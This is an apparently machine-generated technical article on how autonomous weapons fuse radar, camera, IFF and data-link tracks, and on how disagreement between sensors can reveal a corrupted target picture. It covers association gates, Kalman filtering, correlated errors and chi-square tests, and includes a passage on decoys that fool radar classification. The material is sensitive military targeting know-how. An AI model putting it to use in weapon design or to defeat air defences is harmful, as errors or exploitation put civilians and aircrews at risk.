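# Disagreement between sensors as a sign that an autonomous weapon's target picture is wrong

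## How several sensors build one picture of a target

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on such weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. The department meant it to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks rarer and less harmful. International forums have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American definition may change, because the president gave the department 90 days to update the directive in a memorandum on June 5, 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the term should cover the software that combines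 sensor feeds and picks targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

Weapons differ in how much of this a person still does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, while someone watches and can call off the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticises the interchangeable use of such terms. The difference is large for sensor errors, because the person is a check on bad data. Bath, Boswell and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote in *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (2005) that people still made most military identification decisions, with automatic systems supplying an input. Without that person, the weapon itself has to detect inconsistencies in its data.

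An autonomous weapon works from its target picture, which is its current estimate of what objects are present, where they are, how they move and what they are. The picture consists mostly of tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, with a stated uncertainty and usually an identity label. The label can fall between hostile and friend. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a mathematical study of identification, uses five labels from a developmental system for the US Navy's Aegis warships: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. In general, only the hostile label leads directly to an attack.

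Every target picture contains some error. A picture is corrupted when the error is serious enough to change whether the weapon should fire or what it should fire at. If a track places an airliner 100 metres from its true position but the weapon still correctly leaves it alone, the picture is not corrupted. Labelling the same airliner "hostile" would corrupt the picture, even if the position were exact.

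Take an air-defence weapon beside an airfield. One aircraft is 20 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres a second, so the weapon has 80 seconds before it arrives. Five sources feed the target picture: a radar, a visible-light camera, an infrared camera, an identification system that questions the aircraft by radio, and a track that a ship sends over a data link. (The figures for this weapon, here and below, are illustrative.)

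Combining the five into one estimate is called fusion. *Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) gives several reasons why this works better than relying on any single source. Combining independent observations reduces random error, and sensors in different places see the object from different angles. Different types of sensor can also cover each other's weaknesses. Suppose the radar fixes the aircraft's distance to within 20 metres and its sideways position to within 35 metres, while the infrared camera fixes the sideways position to within 3.5 metres but gives no distance. Together they place the aircraft in a region 20 metres deep and 3.5 metres across.

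### What radar, cameras and data links measure

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after 133 microseconds came from an object 20 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna beam gives the object's bearing and elevation, and a shift in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Measuring sideways speed takes several looks. An ordinary echo gives little information about what the object is, although some radars compare the echo's fine structure with stored signatures, a method called non-cooperative target recognition.

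A radar's error in measuring distance stays roughly constant as the target gets farther away, but an error in bearing shifts the target's apparent position more at longer range. An error of a tenth of a degree shifts it by 35 metres at 20 kilometres and by 70 metres at 40. Birds, rain and hills also return echoes. Reflection off the sea can produce a ghost of a low-flying aircraft or distort its measured height. Two aircraft close together can merge into one echo, and a jammer can hide the echo or imitate it.

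The visible-light camera measures direction much better and records shape and markings, but a single camera does not measure distance. How much shape it captures depends on optics and air. An aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan, flying straight at the camera from 20 kilometres away, spans half a thousandth of a radian, or about 57 pixels if a sensor 2,000 pixels wide covers one degree of sky. Haze and turbulence blur much of that detail, and darkness or cloud hides the aircraft. In good light, the typical mistake is misclassifying an aircraft because an unfamiliar angle makes it look like another type.

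Infrared cameras record heat radiation, so they work at night, and hot engines stand out at long distances. They too give direction without distance, and thick cloud blocks their view. An aircraft whose skin is about as warm as the background behind it fades from the image, while sunlit cloud edges and decoy flares can look like aircraft. The image is usually coarser than a visible one, so it is poorer evidence of the target's type.

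An off-board track, one that another platform has made and sent over a data link, can provide information that a weapon's own sensors cannot get. Bath and colleagues describe a US Navy network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, in which a ship can attack a target using only data from other platforms. That network shares individual sensor measurements, and each ship computes its own nearly identical picture from them. Other links send finished tracks, which include any errors caused by the sender's mistaken position, misaligned antenna or late clock. If a track's time stamp is wrong by two seconds, the track will be 500 metres away from an aircraft moving at 250 metres a second.

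A subtler problem with off-board data is that they may not be fully independent of the weapon's own readings. Ralston points out that identification data on a network come from many origins, perhaps including an earlier reading by the same kind of sensor that the receiving weapon carries. Newman and Mitzel guard against a related form of double counting in their own system by requiring the software at each sensor to pass on only what that sensor measured. If it mixed in outside information, fusion could count the same outside fact several times as if it were new evidence.

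### Identification friend or foe

The remaining source, identification friend or foe (IFF), relies on a reply from the aircraft itself. An interrogator sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. The delay and direction of the reply also give a rough position. Civil airliners answer some modes with a four-digit code, and an enemy could do the same. The military modes use encryption. The interrogator and transponder share a secret key that changes on a schedule, and a transponder without the current key cannot produce a valid reply.

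A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much harder to interpret. The aircraft may be an enemy, a civilian that never had a key, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off, loaded with an expired key, or blocked by a wing during a turn. The interrogator itself may also be broken, in which case it will receive no reply from any aircraft. A broken interrogator is easier to test for than the other causes if a known friend is in range, but a weapon following a single aircraft has no other aircraft to query. Such silence has played a part in real shootdowns.

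Ralston's study gives a way to quantify the imbalance between a reply and silence. In the worked example, which uses invented values, a friendly aircraft gives a positive reply 60% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time. A reply therefore multiplies the odds that the aircraft is friendly by six (0.6 divided by 0.1). Friendly aircraft are silent 40% of the time and hostile ones 90%, so silence multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by only 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4). If 90% of all the aircraft are friendly, a silent one still has an 80% chance of being friendly.

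Better encryption does little to make silence stronger evidence of a hostile aircraft. If it cut the chance of a false reply from a hostile aircraft from 10% to 0.1%, a reply would favour a friend by 600 to 1, but silence would favour a hostile by only 2.5 to 1, up from 2.25. For silence to be informative, friends have to answer reliably. If 99% of them did, silence would favour a hostile by about 100 to 1. But Ralston counts neutral aircraft among the friends, and civilians have no key. If one in twenty of these non-hostile aircraft were an airliner, the ratio would drop to about 17 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the traffic around the weapon as well as on its equipment.

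### Deciding which measurements belong together

Before fusion can combine a radar echo, a hot spot in an infrared image and a track from a ship, the system has to decide that all three concern the same aircraft. This step is called association. The usual method predicts where each existing track should be at the time of the new measurement, then draws a region around the prediction, called a gate. The gate's size reflects the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement. A measurement inside the gate may belong to the track, and one outside every gate may start a new track. Where several pairings are possible, the system can accept the most likely one at once, or keep several and use later data to choose between them. Newman and Mitzel used the second approach in a system for finding vehicles and other targets on the ground, repeatedly updating the likelihood of each competing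 set of pairings.

Once a measurement has its track, a Kalman filter commonly does the combining; the Navy network that Bath and colleagues describe uses one. In one dimension the rule is short:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the predicted sideways position has an uncertainty of 70 metres and the radar measurement has one of 35 metres, K is 0.8. The estimate moves four-fifths of the way to the measurement, and its calculated uncertainty falls to 31 metres.

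That last figure depends only on P and R, so it would be 31 metres whether the measurement matched the prediction or was 200 metres away from it. A basic Kalman filter calculates the same uncertainty after using a contradictory measurement as after using a confirming one, so detecting the contradiction requires a separate check.

Association also determines whether the system can detect a disagreement between sensors. Suppose the ship's track, with its two-second timing error, lies 500 metres behind the weapon's own. If the gate is wide enough, the system pairs the two tracks and the 500-metre discrepancy is visible. If the gate is too narrow, the system concludes that there are two aircraft, one following the other. The target picture then contains an aircraft that does not exist, but the system finds no disagreement because each track matches the source that feeds it.

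The opposite mistake is to join data from different aircraft, which can happen even when every sensor is working properly. For example, a friendly jet may cross close to the incoming aircraft and answer the IFF query, and the system may attach the reply to the wrong track. The system then labels an enemy as a friend and, if the labels swap, the friend as an enemy. The same mistake can occur across a gap in the data. The Navy network can join the pieces of a track on either side of a gap, which Bath and colleagues find particularly valuable when the identification came before the gap. If the join is wrong, the system assigns a correct identification to another aircraft.

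### Noise, bias and fault

For a single quantity such as bearing, a simple model of a measurement is

measurement = true value + bias + noise

Noise is random error within the sensor's specification. It differs from one measurement to the next, so averaging n independent measurements reduces it by a factor of the square root of n. Bias is error that stays constant or changes slowly, such as the error from a radar antenna mounted slightly off its true direction, and averaging does not reduce it.

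If the radar's bearing noise is 0.1 degrees and its antenna points 0.3 degrees too far to the right, then at 20 kilometres the noise amounts to 35 metres and the bias to 105. Averaging 25 measurements, corrected for the aircraft's motion, reduces the noise to 7 metres but leaves the bias at 105. A filter that models only the noise will report a position accurate to about 7 metres when the error is fifteen times as large. More data from the same radar will make the track steadier and reduce its stated uncertainty without bringing it closer to the aircraft.

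The fusion software relies on a description of each source's errors, called its error model, and a source has a fault when its errors exceed what that model allows. If the model allows for a misalignment of up to a twentieth of a degree, the antenna above has a fault, in this case a bias. Another radar's noise may triple, or a camera may freeze and keep sending the same image, with no noise at all. A working camera in fog also has a fault in this sense if the software still treats it as a camera in clear air. A careless error model can therefore make a sound sensor look faulty, and one that allows for very large errors can hide a bad sensor indefinitely.

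### Three kinds of disagreement

Two sources disagree when their answers to the same question cannot both be right, or are very unlikely to both be right. For a target picture, the questions are whether an object exists, where it is and how it moves, and what it is. At one moment in the example, the answers might be as follows.

| Source | Is something there? | Where, and how is it moving? | What is it? |
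|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Yes | 20.0 km away, bearing 40.0°, closing at 250 m/s | No answer |
| Visible-light camera | Yes | Bearing 40.0°, no distance | A jet, perhaps a small airliner |
| Infrared camera | Yes | Bearing 40.0°, no distance | No answer |
| IFF | No answer | No answer | No reply |
| Off-board track | Yes | 20.5 km away, bearing 40.0°, closing at 250 m/s | Hostile |

Several cells hold no answer, and a missing answer does not contradict the other sensors. This causes the most confusion over existence, because a sensor that detects nothing may be looking at empty sky or may be unable to see the aircraft. How strongly a blank result counts against the aircraft's existence depends on the sensor's chance of detecting it. If the infrared camera detects 95% of such aircraft in clear air and rarely raises a false alarm, a blank image is roughly 20-to-1 evidence against the radar's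 track. In cloud, where the camera might detect 5%, a blank image is almost no evidence.

Some disagreements about whether a target exists are lost before fusion begins. Newman and Mitzel observe that each sensor system normally applies its own detection threshold and discards faint signals, along with data it classifies as corrupted, even though those data could often support or contradict what other sensors report. Their remedy was to lower the thresholds and reject data during fusion instead. This catches faint targets but produces many more false candidates to sort through.

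On the second question, the radar and the ship's track in the table differ by 500 metres. Distance and speed are numbers, so one can measure the gap and compare it with the stated uncertainties. The same applies to motion, as when one source shows the aircraft descending and another shows it climbing.

Disagreement about identity can't be measured in metres. Formal measures of such conflict exist, but they have their own difficulties. Here the ship's label is "hostile" and the camera's most likely match is an airliner. The lack of an IFF reply doesn't help to decide between the two, because neither an airliner nor an enemy would answer the encrypted query. In Ralston's worked example, the possible outputs of four sources (IFF, radar signature recognition, visual observation and a data network) combine in 54 ways. Even if IFF silence is treated as no evidence either way, 31 of the 54 combinations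 include at least one indication of a friend and at least one of a hostile. Many of those combinations are improbable, but a weapon needs a rule for each.

The 500 metres in the table might come from a slow clock on the ship and have no bearing on whether to fire. Or the ship might be tracking a different aircraft, and the weapon is about to attach that aircraft's "hostile" label to an airliner. If the ship's track had been only the weapon's own radar data sent back to it, the two tracks would have matched to the metre, and both would have contained any radar error. When does disagreement between sources indicate an error in the target picture, and when does an error produce no disagreement?

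## What a disagreement proves and what agreement does not

Suppose the weapon's radar shows the aircraft descending while the ship's track shows it climbing. The inference from this contradiction to an error is a short argument with five premises:

1. Both sources answer the same question.
2. Their answers are about the same object.
3. Their answers are about the same moment.
4. Both sources are able to answer.
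5. The answers contradict each other.

If all five premises hold, at least one of the answers is wrong. This argument applies to any pair of sources, however they work. It does not identify which answer is wrong, and both may be. The fifth premise is simple for labels such as "friend" and "hostile". For positions and speeds it requires a statistical threshold, because two noisy measurements almost never match exactly.

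Agreement does not prove correctness. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, any score from zero to perfect is still possible.

### Contradictions that are only apparent

Each of the first four premises can fail while every sensor works correctly. The answers may be about different objects, for example when the weapon merges an airliner and a nearby fighter into one track. The camera's "airliner" and the ship's "hostile" are then both correct, but a missile fired at that track could hit the airliner.

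Old data cause a similar problem. Suppose the ship's track is five seconds old and correctly time-stamped, and the weapon projects it forward in a straight line. If the aircraft went into a 3 g turn just after the ship's measurement, it is now about 360 metres from the projected position. Both the ship's measurement and the radar's were correct when they were made. Identity data can also be out of date. An aircraft that gave no IFF reply a minute ago, when its own wing blocked the antenna, may give a valid reply now without contradicting the earlier result.

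Two labels can also seem to conflict when they describe different properties. "Military aircraft" describes a type and "friendly" describes an allegiance, so a friendly fighter fits both. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to sort such cases. It studies software that assigns noun phrases to categories, some of which exclude each other, like "city" and "animal", while others contain one another's members, as "animal" contains "cat". If the outputs violate either relation, at least one classifier is wrong.

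The labels "fighter" and "airliner" exclude each other. Every fighter is a military aircraft, so two sources that report "fighter" and "military aircraft" agree even though the words differ. "Military aircraft" and "friendly" cannot conflict because neither label excludes or includes the other. Platanios and colleagues also allow soft rules that hold only with some probability, and the "hostile" and "airliner" labels from the earlier example need one. Hostile airliners are rare, but air forces fly converted airliners as tankers and surveillance aircraft. Someone has to write these relations down before the software can count contradictions.

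### When one sensor cannot see the object

In the camera described earlier, a drone half a metre across spans about 11 pixels at 5 kilometres and fewer than three at 20 kilometres. If only the radar detects the drone at 20 kilometres, the fourth premise does not hold.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested how often cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, detect the same objects. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and compared the results with objects that people had already marked. They sorted each object into one of four groups: found by both detectors, by the camera only, by the lidar only, or by neither. The full database holds about 0.4 million objects from three public collections, and the main analysis used 187,544 objects from one of them,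 nuScenes.

| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 23.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 31.0% |

An object's size strongly affected whether only one sensor found it. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, 13.7% of pedestrians, 5.3% of cars and 2.9% of trucks. Small objects return few laser points, while even a distant truck returns enough for the lidar to detect. Distance also mattered, in combination with size. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where the laser points have thinned out but the image is still sharp enough to show small objects. The lidar found 7 percentage points more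 of the objects than the camera in front of the car and 20 more behind it, probably because the rear camera has a wider lens.

A system that treated every detection by only one sensor as a sign of corruption would raise an alarm on 31% of real objects even when nothing was broken. The alarm is more informative where both sensors normally detect the object. For cars closer than 30 metres that returned at least 50 laser points, both detectors found the object 89% of the time, so a miss by one of them is unusual.

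These percentages will not apply to a weapon. The study covers distances of tens of metres rather than kilometres, has no radar or infrared, and leaves out weather and lighting. It also starts from real objects, so it counts misses but not false detections. The percentages also depend on the software. With the weakest of three camera detectors, the camera-only share of pedestrians fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. But the share was higher for pedestrians than for cars with all three detectors and in all three collections. This makes it plausible that other sensor pairs also have regular blind spots, which engineers could map before deployment.

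With a decoy, all five premises hold and one answer is wrong, but no sensor is broken. For example, a small drone can carry a reflector that gives it the radar echo of a bomber. The radar measures the echo accurately, and its software classifies the drone as a bomber. The infrared camera records a small, cool object, and its software classifies it as not a bomber. The mistake is in the radar software's rule that a large echo means a large aircraft. A self-test of the radar would find no fault, and switching the radar off would lose a correct measurement of the drone's distance.

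### Less disagreement can mean more shared error

When the premises hold, the rate of disagreement has an exact relation to the error rates. Let two sources classify each aircraft as friend or hostile. Source 1 is wrong at rate e1, source 2 at rate e2, and both are wrong about the same aircraft at rate e12. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always identical, so the sources disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone. Source 1 is wrong alone at rate e1 − e12 and source 2 at rate e2 − e12. The disagreement rate d is the sum:

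d = e1 + e2 − 2·e12

Suppose e1 is 0.05 and e2 is 0.08. The disagreement rate then depends entirely on how the errors overlap.

| Overlap of errors | e12 | d | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0 | 0.130 | 0% |
| Independent | 0.004 | 0.122 | 0.5% |
| Fully nested: source 2 shares every error of source 1 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 5.2% |

The nested pair disagrees a quarter as often as the independent pair, but its agreed answers are wrong eleven times as often. They are also slightly less reliable than source 1 alone, which is wrong 5% of the time.

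In the driving data, the camera and lidar disagreed slightly less often at long range, even though each missed far more objects there. Within 10 metres, the camera missed 18.7% of objects, the lidar missed 15.6%, and both missed 5.2%, so they disagreed on 23.9%. Beyond 50 metres, the camera missed 77.1%, the lidar missed 62.1%, and both missed 58.3%, so they disagreed on 22.6%. In three-quarters of the cases where they agreed at that range, both had missed the object.

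*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of AI models that check one another, calls e12 false agreement and treats it as the error that any check based on disagreement misses. It defines coverage as the fraction of the more accurate source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing. In the example, coverage is 92% if the errors are independent and zero if they are nested. The study warns against choosing a second source only because it is different. An independent source that is wrong 30% of the time shares errors with source 1 in 1.5% of cases, nearly four times as many as the independent source in the table.

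A disagreement rate gives a lower limit on error. Since e12 cannot be negative, e1 + e2 is at least d, so at least one source has an error rate of d/2 or more. If two sources disagree on 12.2% of aircraft, at least one of them is wrong on at least 6.1%. The disagreement rate gives no upper limit on error, because two sources that never disagree could both be wrong about every aircraft.

With three or more possible answers, such as friend, neutral and hostile, two sources can both be wrong and still disagree. Let s be the rate at which they give the same wrong answer. The formula becomes

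d = e1 + e2 − e12 − s

If the errors are nested as before but the two wrong answers match only half the time, s is 0.025, d rises from 0.030 to 0.055, and disagreement exposes half of the joint errors. The main concern is therefore s, the rate at which both sensors give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise measures joint failure separately from agreement on the same wrong answer.

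Two wrong sensors are less likely to agree when errors are spread across many possible answers, but the available measurements of this spread come from language models. In one test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each question had three wrong choices, so two models that were both wrong would match a third of the time if they guessed at random. Of the pairs tested, 97.5% matched more often than that. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a confident consensus can be wrong only if most of the errors fall on a single wrong answer, and finds that they usually do. Sensors may behave differently, but a good decoy could also concentrate their errors, because it is designed to produce one particular wrong answer.

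### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The formula contains error rates that nobody can observe in the field, where the true identities are unknown. In 2014 Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, asked whether agreement rates, which anyone can count, are enough to calculate them. With two sources they are not. With three sources whose errors are independent, e12 equals e1 × e2, and the same holds for the other pairs. That leaves three equations and three unknowns. Writing d12, d13 and d23 for the disagreement rates of the three pairs, the solution for source 1 is

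1 − 2·e1 = √[(1 − 2·d12)(1 − 2·d13) / (1 − 2·d23)]

If we add a third source that is wrong 10% of the time to the earlier example, the pairs disagree at rates of 0.122, 0.140 and 0.164, and the formula correctly gives source 1 an error rate of 0.05. This result depends on assuming that the sources are better than chance, because changing every error rate from e to 1 − e would leave all the agreement rates the same.

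The method breaks down when errors overlap. If sources 1 and 2 have nested errors and source 3 is independent of both, the first two disagree only 3.0% of the time. The formula then gives source 1 an error rate of −0.2%, source 2 a rate of 3.2% instead of 8%, and source 3 a rate of 14.1% instead of 10%. It underestimates the error rates of the two sources that fail together and overestimates that of the independent one.

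Platanios and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. They used classifiers that sort noun phrases into 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled examples for most categories, and hid the labels from the method. Each classifier used different evidence, such as spelling or the surrounding verbs, and the designers had tried to keep the errors independent. But the independence formula missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some results were impossible values. Their measure of dependence, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two classifiers are wrong together twice as often as independence predicts, averaged 8.2.

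Their better method drops the assumption of independence. The equations then have more unknowns than they can determine, so the method uses the solution with the least dependence between errors. This cut the average miss to 0.5 points. In a second experiment, on brain scans of people reading a novel, the average miss was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. A weapon has about four sources, and often only two or three of them can answer a given question. The method will also tend to underestimate the error rates of sources that fail together, because it favours solutions with little shared error. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in a simpler scheme, where a second model checks the first. If the checker makes similar mistakes, the estimated accuracy is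 too high.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, accepts the general agreement equations but argues that the solution for three independent sources is wrong because it confuses independence overall with independence within each class. Suppose half of all aircraft are hostile, and each of three sources is wrong on 1% of friends and 19% of hostiles, for an overall error rate of 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each class, two of them are wrong together 1.8% of the time, rather than the 1% expected under overall independence, because hostile aircraft are harder for all of them to identify. The formula then returns an error rate of 9% for each source instead of 10%. The objection is correct, though the underestimate is small in this case and grows as the classes differ more in difficulty.

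Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a replacement that counts all eight patterns in which three sources can vote, rather than only how often they agree. These counts are used to calculate how common each class is and how accurate each source is on each class. The calculation gives two solutions, one of which is exactly right if the errors are independent within each class. Some impossible results prove that the errors are dependent, but errors can also be dependent when the result looks sensible. None of the paper's tests had fully independent errors, and even slight dependence was a problem.

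In his later work, he no longer estimates accuracy and only checks whether the sources could all meet a required standard. For example, two sources each classify ten aircraft. One labels nine of them hostile and the other labels one hostile. The standard is to be right about at least 80% of the hostile aircraft and at least 80% of the friendly ones. The first source could meet it only if at least nine of the ten are hostile, and the second only if at most one is. So at least one source falls short, and we can conclude this without knowing the aircraft's true identities.

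Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applied the idea to two graders who made 25 comparisons of paired chatbot answers, each time choosing the first, the second or a tie. The method checked all 351 ways the correct answers could be divided among these three options. In every case, at least one grader was no more than about 46% accurate on at least one option. One grader was actually right on only 14% of the ties, so the alarm proved that a problem existed but understated it.

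This kind of alarm has no false positives, provided the questions have correct answers. It does not identify which source is failing, and it does not go off if all the sources agree on the same wrong answers. It also needs a batch of decisions. For a single aircraft, it reduces to the original argument that two contradictory answers cannot both be right. It is therefore more useful for checking a group of sensors over weeks of operation than for deciding whether to fire.

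### How many alarms are true

A check that runs before each shot will have false alarms, because old data, blind sensors and ordinary noise also produce apparent contradictions. How much an alarm means depends on how common corrupted pictures are. Suppose the picture is corrupted in 1 of every 1,000 engagements, and the check raises an alarm in 90% of corrupted cases and 1% of sound ones. These are invented figures. In 100,000 engagements:

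| | Corrupted picture | Sound picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are true. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would hardly change that share. To make half the alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

An alarm that is right only 8% of the time may still be a good reason to hold fire, because it means the chance of a corrupted picture is 1 in 12 rather than 1 in 1,000. On these figures, holding fire is the better choice if a wrong shot is more than about 11 times as harmful as a missed opportunity to shoot. That would normally be true if the weapon might hit an airliner, but it might not be if a missile is seconds away from hitting the ship.

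An alarm from the same check is more likely to be true where corruption is more common. If an enemy's decoys and jamming corrupt 1 target picture in 20, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, 83% of alarms are true. A fixed rule for responding to alarms will therefore be too cautious in some places or too bold in others.

Repeating the check can help if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A second alarm would then raise the share of true alarms from 8% to 89%. But many causes of false alarms persist from one look to the next. A camera that cannot resolve a distant drone will still fail to resolve it a second later, so the repeated contradiction adds almost no evidence.

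The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In the table, 10 of the 98,911 cases without an alarm are corrupted, about 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the starting rate. That figure assumes that the check detects 90% of corrupted pictures, which no check based on disagreement can do if all the sources share the error in more than 10% of them. If they shared it in 40 of the 100 corrupted pictures, the check could catch at most 60, and the risk when there was no alarm would be at least about 1 in 2,500.

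## Telling a real conflict over position from ordinary noise

When the radar and the ship's track put one aircraft in two places, the standard test for a real conflict compares the gap between the two positions with the spread that noise alone would produce. A gap of 200 metres is alarming if both tracks are accurate to 10 metres, but unremarkable if they are accurate only to 300.

### The scaled distance

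The test takes two tracks that the system has paired as one aircraft and projects them to the same moment. It then calculates

d² = (x1 − x2)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x1 − x2), where S = P1 + P2

Here x1 and x2 are the two estimated positions, each written as a column of coordinates, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. P1 and P2 are the covariance matrices of the tracks, which are tables that give the variance of each coordinate and show how errors in different coordinates vary together. Their sum, S, describes the expected spread of the difference between the two positions. If errors in different coordinates are unrelated, the formula is equivalent to squaring the difference in each coordinate, dividing by the variance of that difference, and adding the results.

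Suppose the weapon's radar track has a standard error of 10 metres in range and 100 metres across the line of sight. This radar measures distance better and bearing worse than the one described earlier. The ship's track has a standard error of 60 metres in both directions. The difference between the two positions then has a variance of 10² + 60² = 3,700 in range and 100² + 60² = 13,600 across, giving standard deviations of 61 and 117 metres.

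| Difference (range, across) | Straight-line gap | d² | Chance of a value this large from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m, 120 m | 130 m | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0 m, 233 m | 233 m | 4.0 | 14% |
| 200 m, 120 m | 233 m | 11.9 | 0.3% |

The last two gaps are the same length, but only the last is suspicious, because most of it lies along the range direction, where noise spreads the difference by only 61 metres instead of 117.

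The chances in the right-hand column come from the chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of squares of independent, normally distributed errors. For two coordinates, noise stays under a threshold of −2 ln(1 − P) with probability P. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) uses this formula for the same test between a measurement and a prediction. The threshold is 9.21 for 99% and 13.8 for 99.9%. The difference of (200 m, 120 m) has a value of 11.9, between the two thresholds. Tracks with more components need higher thresholds, such as 15.1 for 99% with five components.

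Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for some hardware. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, shows error histograms from a small motion sensor that fit a normal curve well. But the errors on the sensor's three magnetic axes were correlated, so a test based only on their variances would use the wrong S.

A value over the threshold is evidence that at least one of five assumptions is false: that both tracks follow the same aircraft, that they refer to the same moment, that their stated errors are correct, that those errors are independent, and that neither source has a fault. Most of the difficulty with the test comes from the first four.

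### The alarm load

A weapon that follows many aircraft might compare 50 pairs of tracks every second. If noise alone puts 1% of them over the threshold, the weapon gets a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real conflicts. The table shows this trade-off for a ship's track with a real range error of 200 metres in addition to the usual noise.

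| Threshold | False alarms from 50 pairs | Chance of catching the 200 m error in one look |
|---|---|---|
| 9.21 | One every 2 seconds | 66% |
| 13.8 | One every 20 seconds | 39% |
| 24.2 | One an hour | 6% |

Another option is to wait for the alarm to repeat. The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) marks a robot's data stream as suspect after a set number of consecutive alarms and as faulty after a larger number. It clears the label only after a run of normal results. If a declaration required three consecutive alarms at the 1% level, independent noise would cause one false declaration every five or six hours across the 50 pairs. Declaring the 200-metre error would take about seven seconds on average, because one look without an alarm restarts the count.

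A weapon could also run the test only on the aircraft it is about to engage. At the 99% threshold, it would then hold back about one in 100 sound shots, but the share of true alarms would still depend on how common corrupted target pictures are.

Air-defence designers faced a similar trade-off when they used the test to decide whether two tracks belonged to one aircraft. M. P. Dana and J. L. Dana describe the US Army's forward air-defence network in a chapter of AGARD's *Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Data Fusion, Tracking and Identification Techniques for Guidance and Control* (1996), a handbook from NATO's aerospace research group. The requirements allowed the network to leave two tracks of the same aircraft unpaired at most 0.4% of the time, and to wrongly pair aircraft 700 metres apart at most 10% of the time. The first requirement called for a threshold of about 18 and the second for one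 of 8.2, so no single threshold met both.

They solved this with two thresholds. The system pairs the tracks below 4.7, keeps them apart above 24.6, and otherwise waits for the next update. A practical version with a third threshold and a scoring rule achieved error rates of 0.25% and 4%. But the decision time was unpredictable. Its standard deviation was about as large as its average, and borderline cases took the longest. For a weapon with 80 seconds, the wait can easily be too long.

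### Tracks that share errors

Adding P1 and P2 is correct only if the errors of the two tracks are independent. Bar-Shalom (1981), in *On the track-to-track correlation problem*, pointed out that earlier work had assumed this and presented a test without the assumption. The expected spread then becomes

S = P1 + P2 − P12 − P21

where P12 and P21 describe how the errors of the two tracks vary together.

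*Multisensor Track-to-Track Association for Tracks with Dependent Errors* (Bar-Shalom and Chen, 2006) emphasises that two separate radars can produce tracks with shared errors. The cause is process noise, the allowance that a tracking filter makes for unpredictable motion. If both filters expect straight flight and the aircraft turns left, both estimates lag to the right of it. Part of the error is then the same in each track, and subtracting one track from the other cancels that part. Past exchanges of data between the platforms have a similar effect, according to *Track Association Using Augmented State Estimates* (Chong and Mori, 2015).

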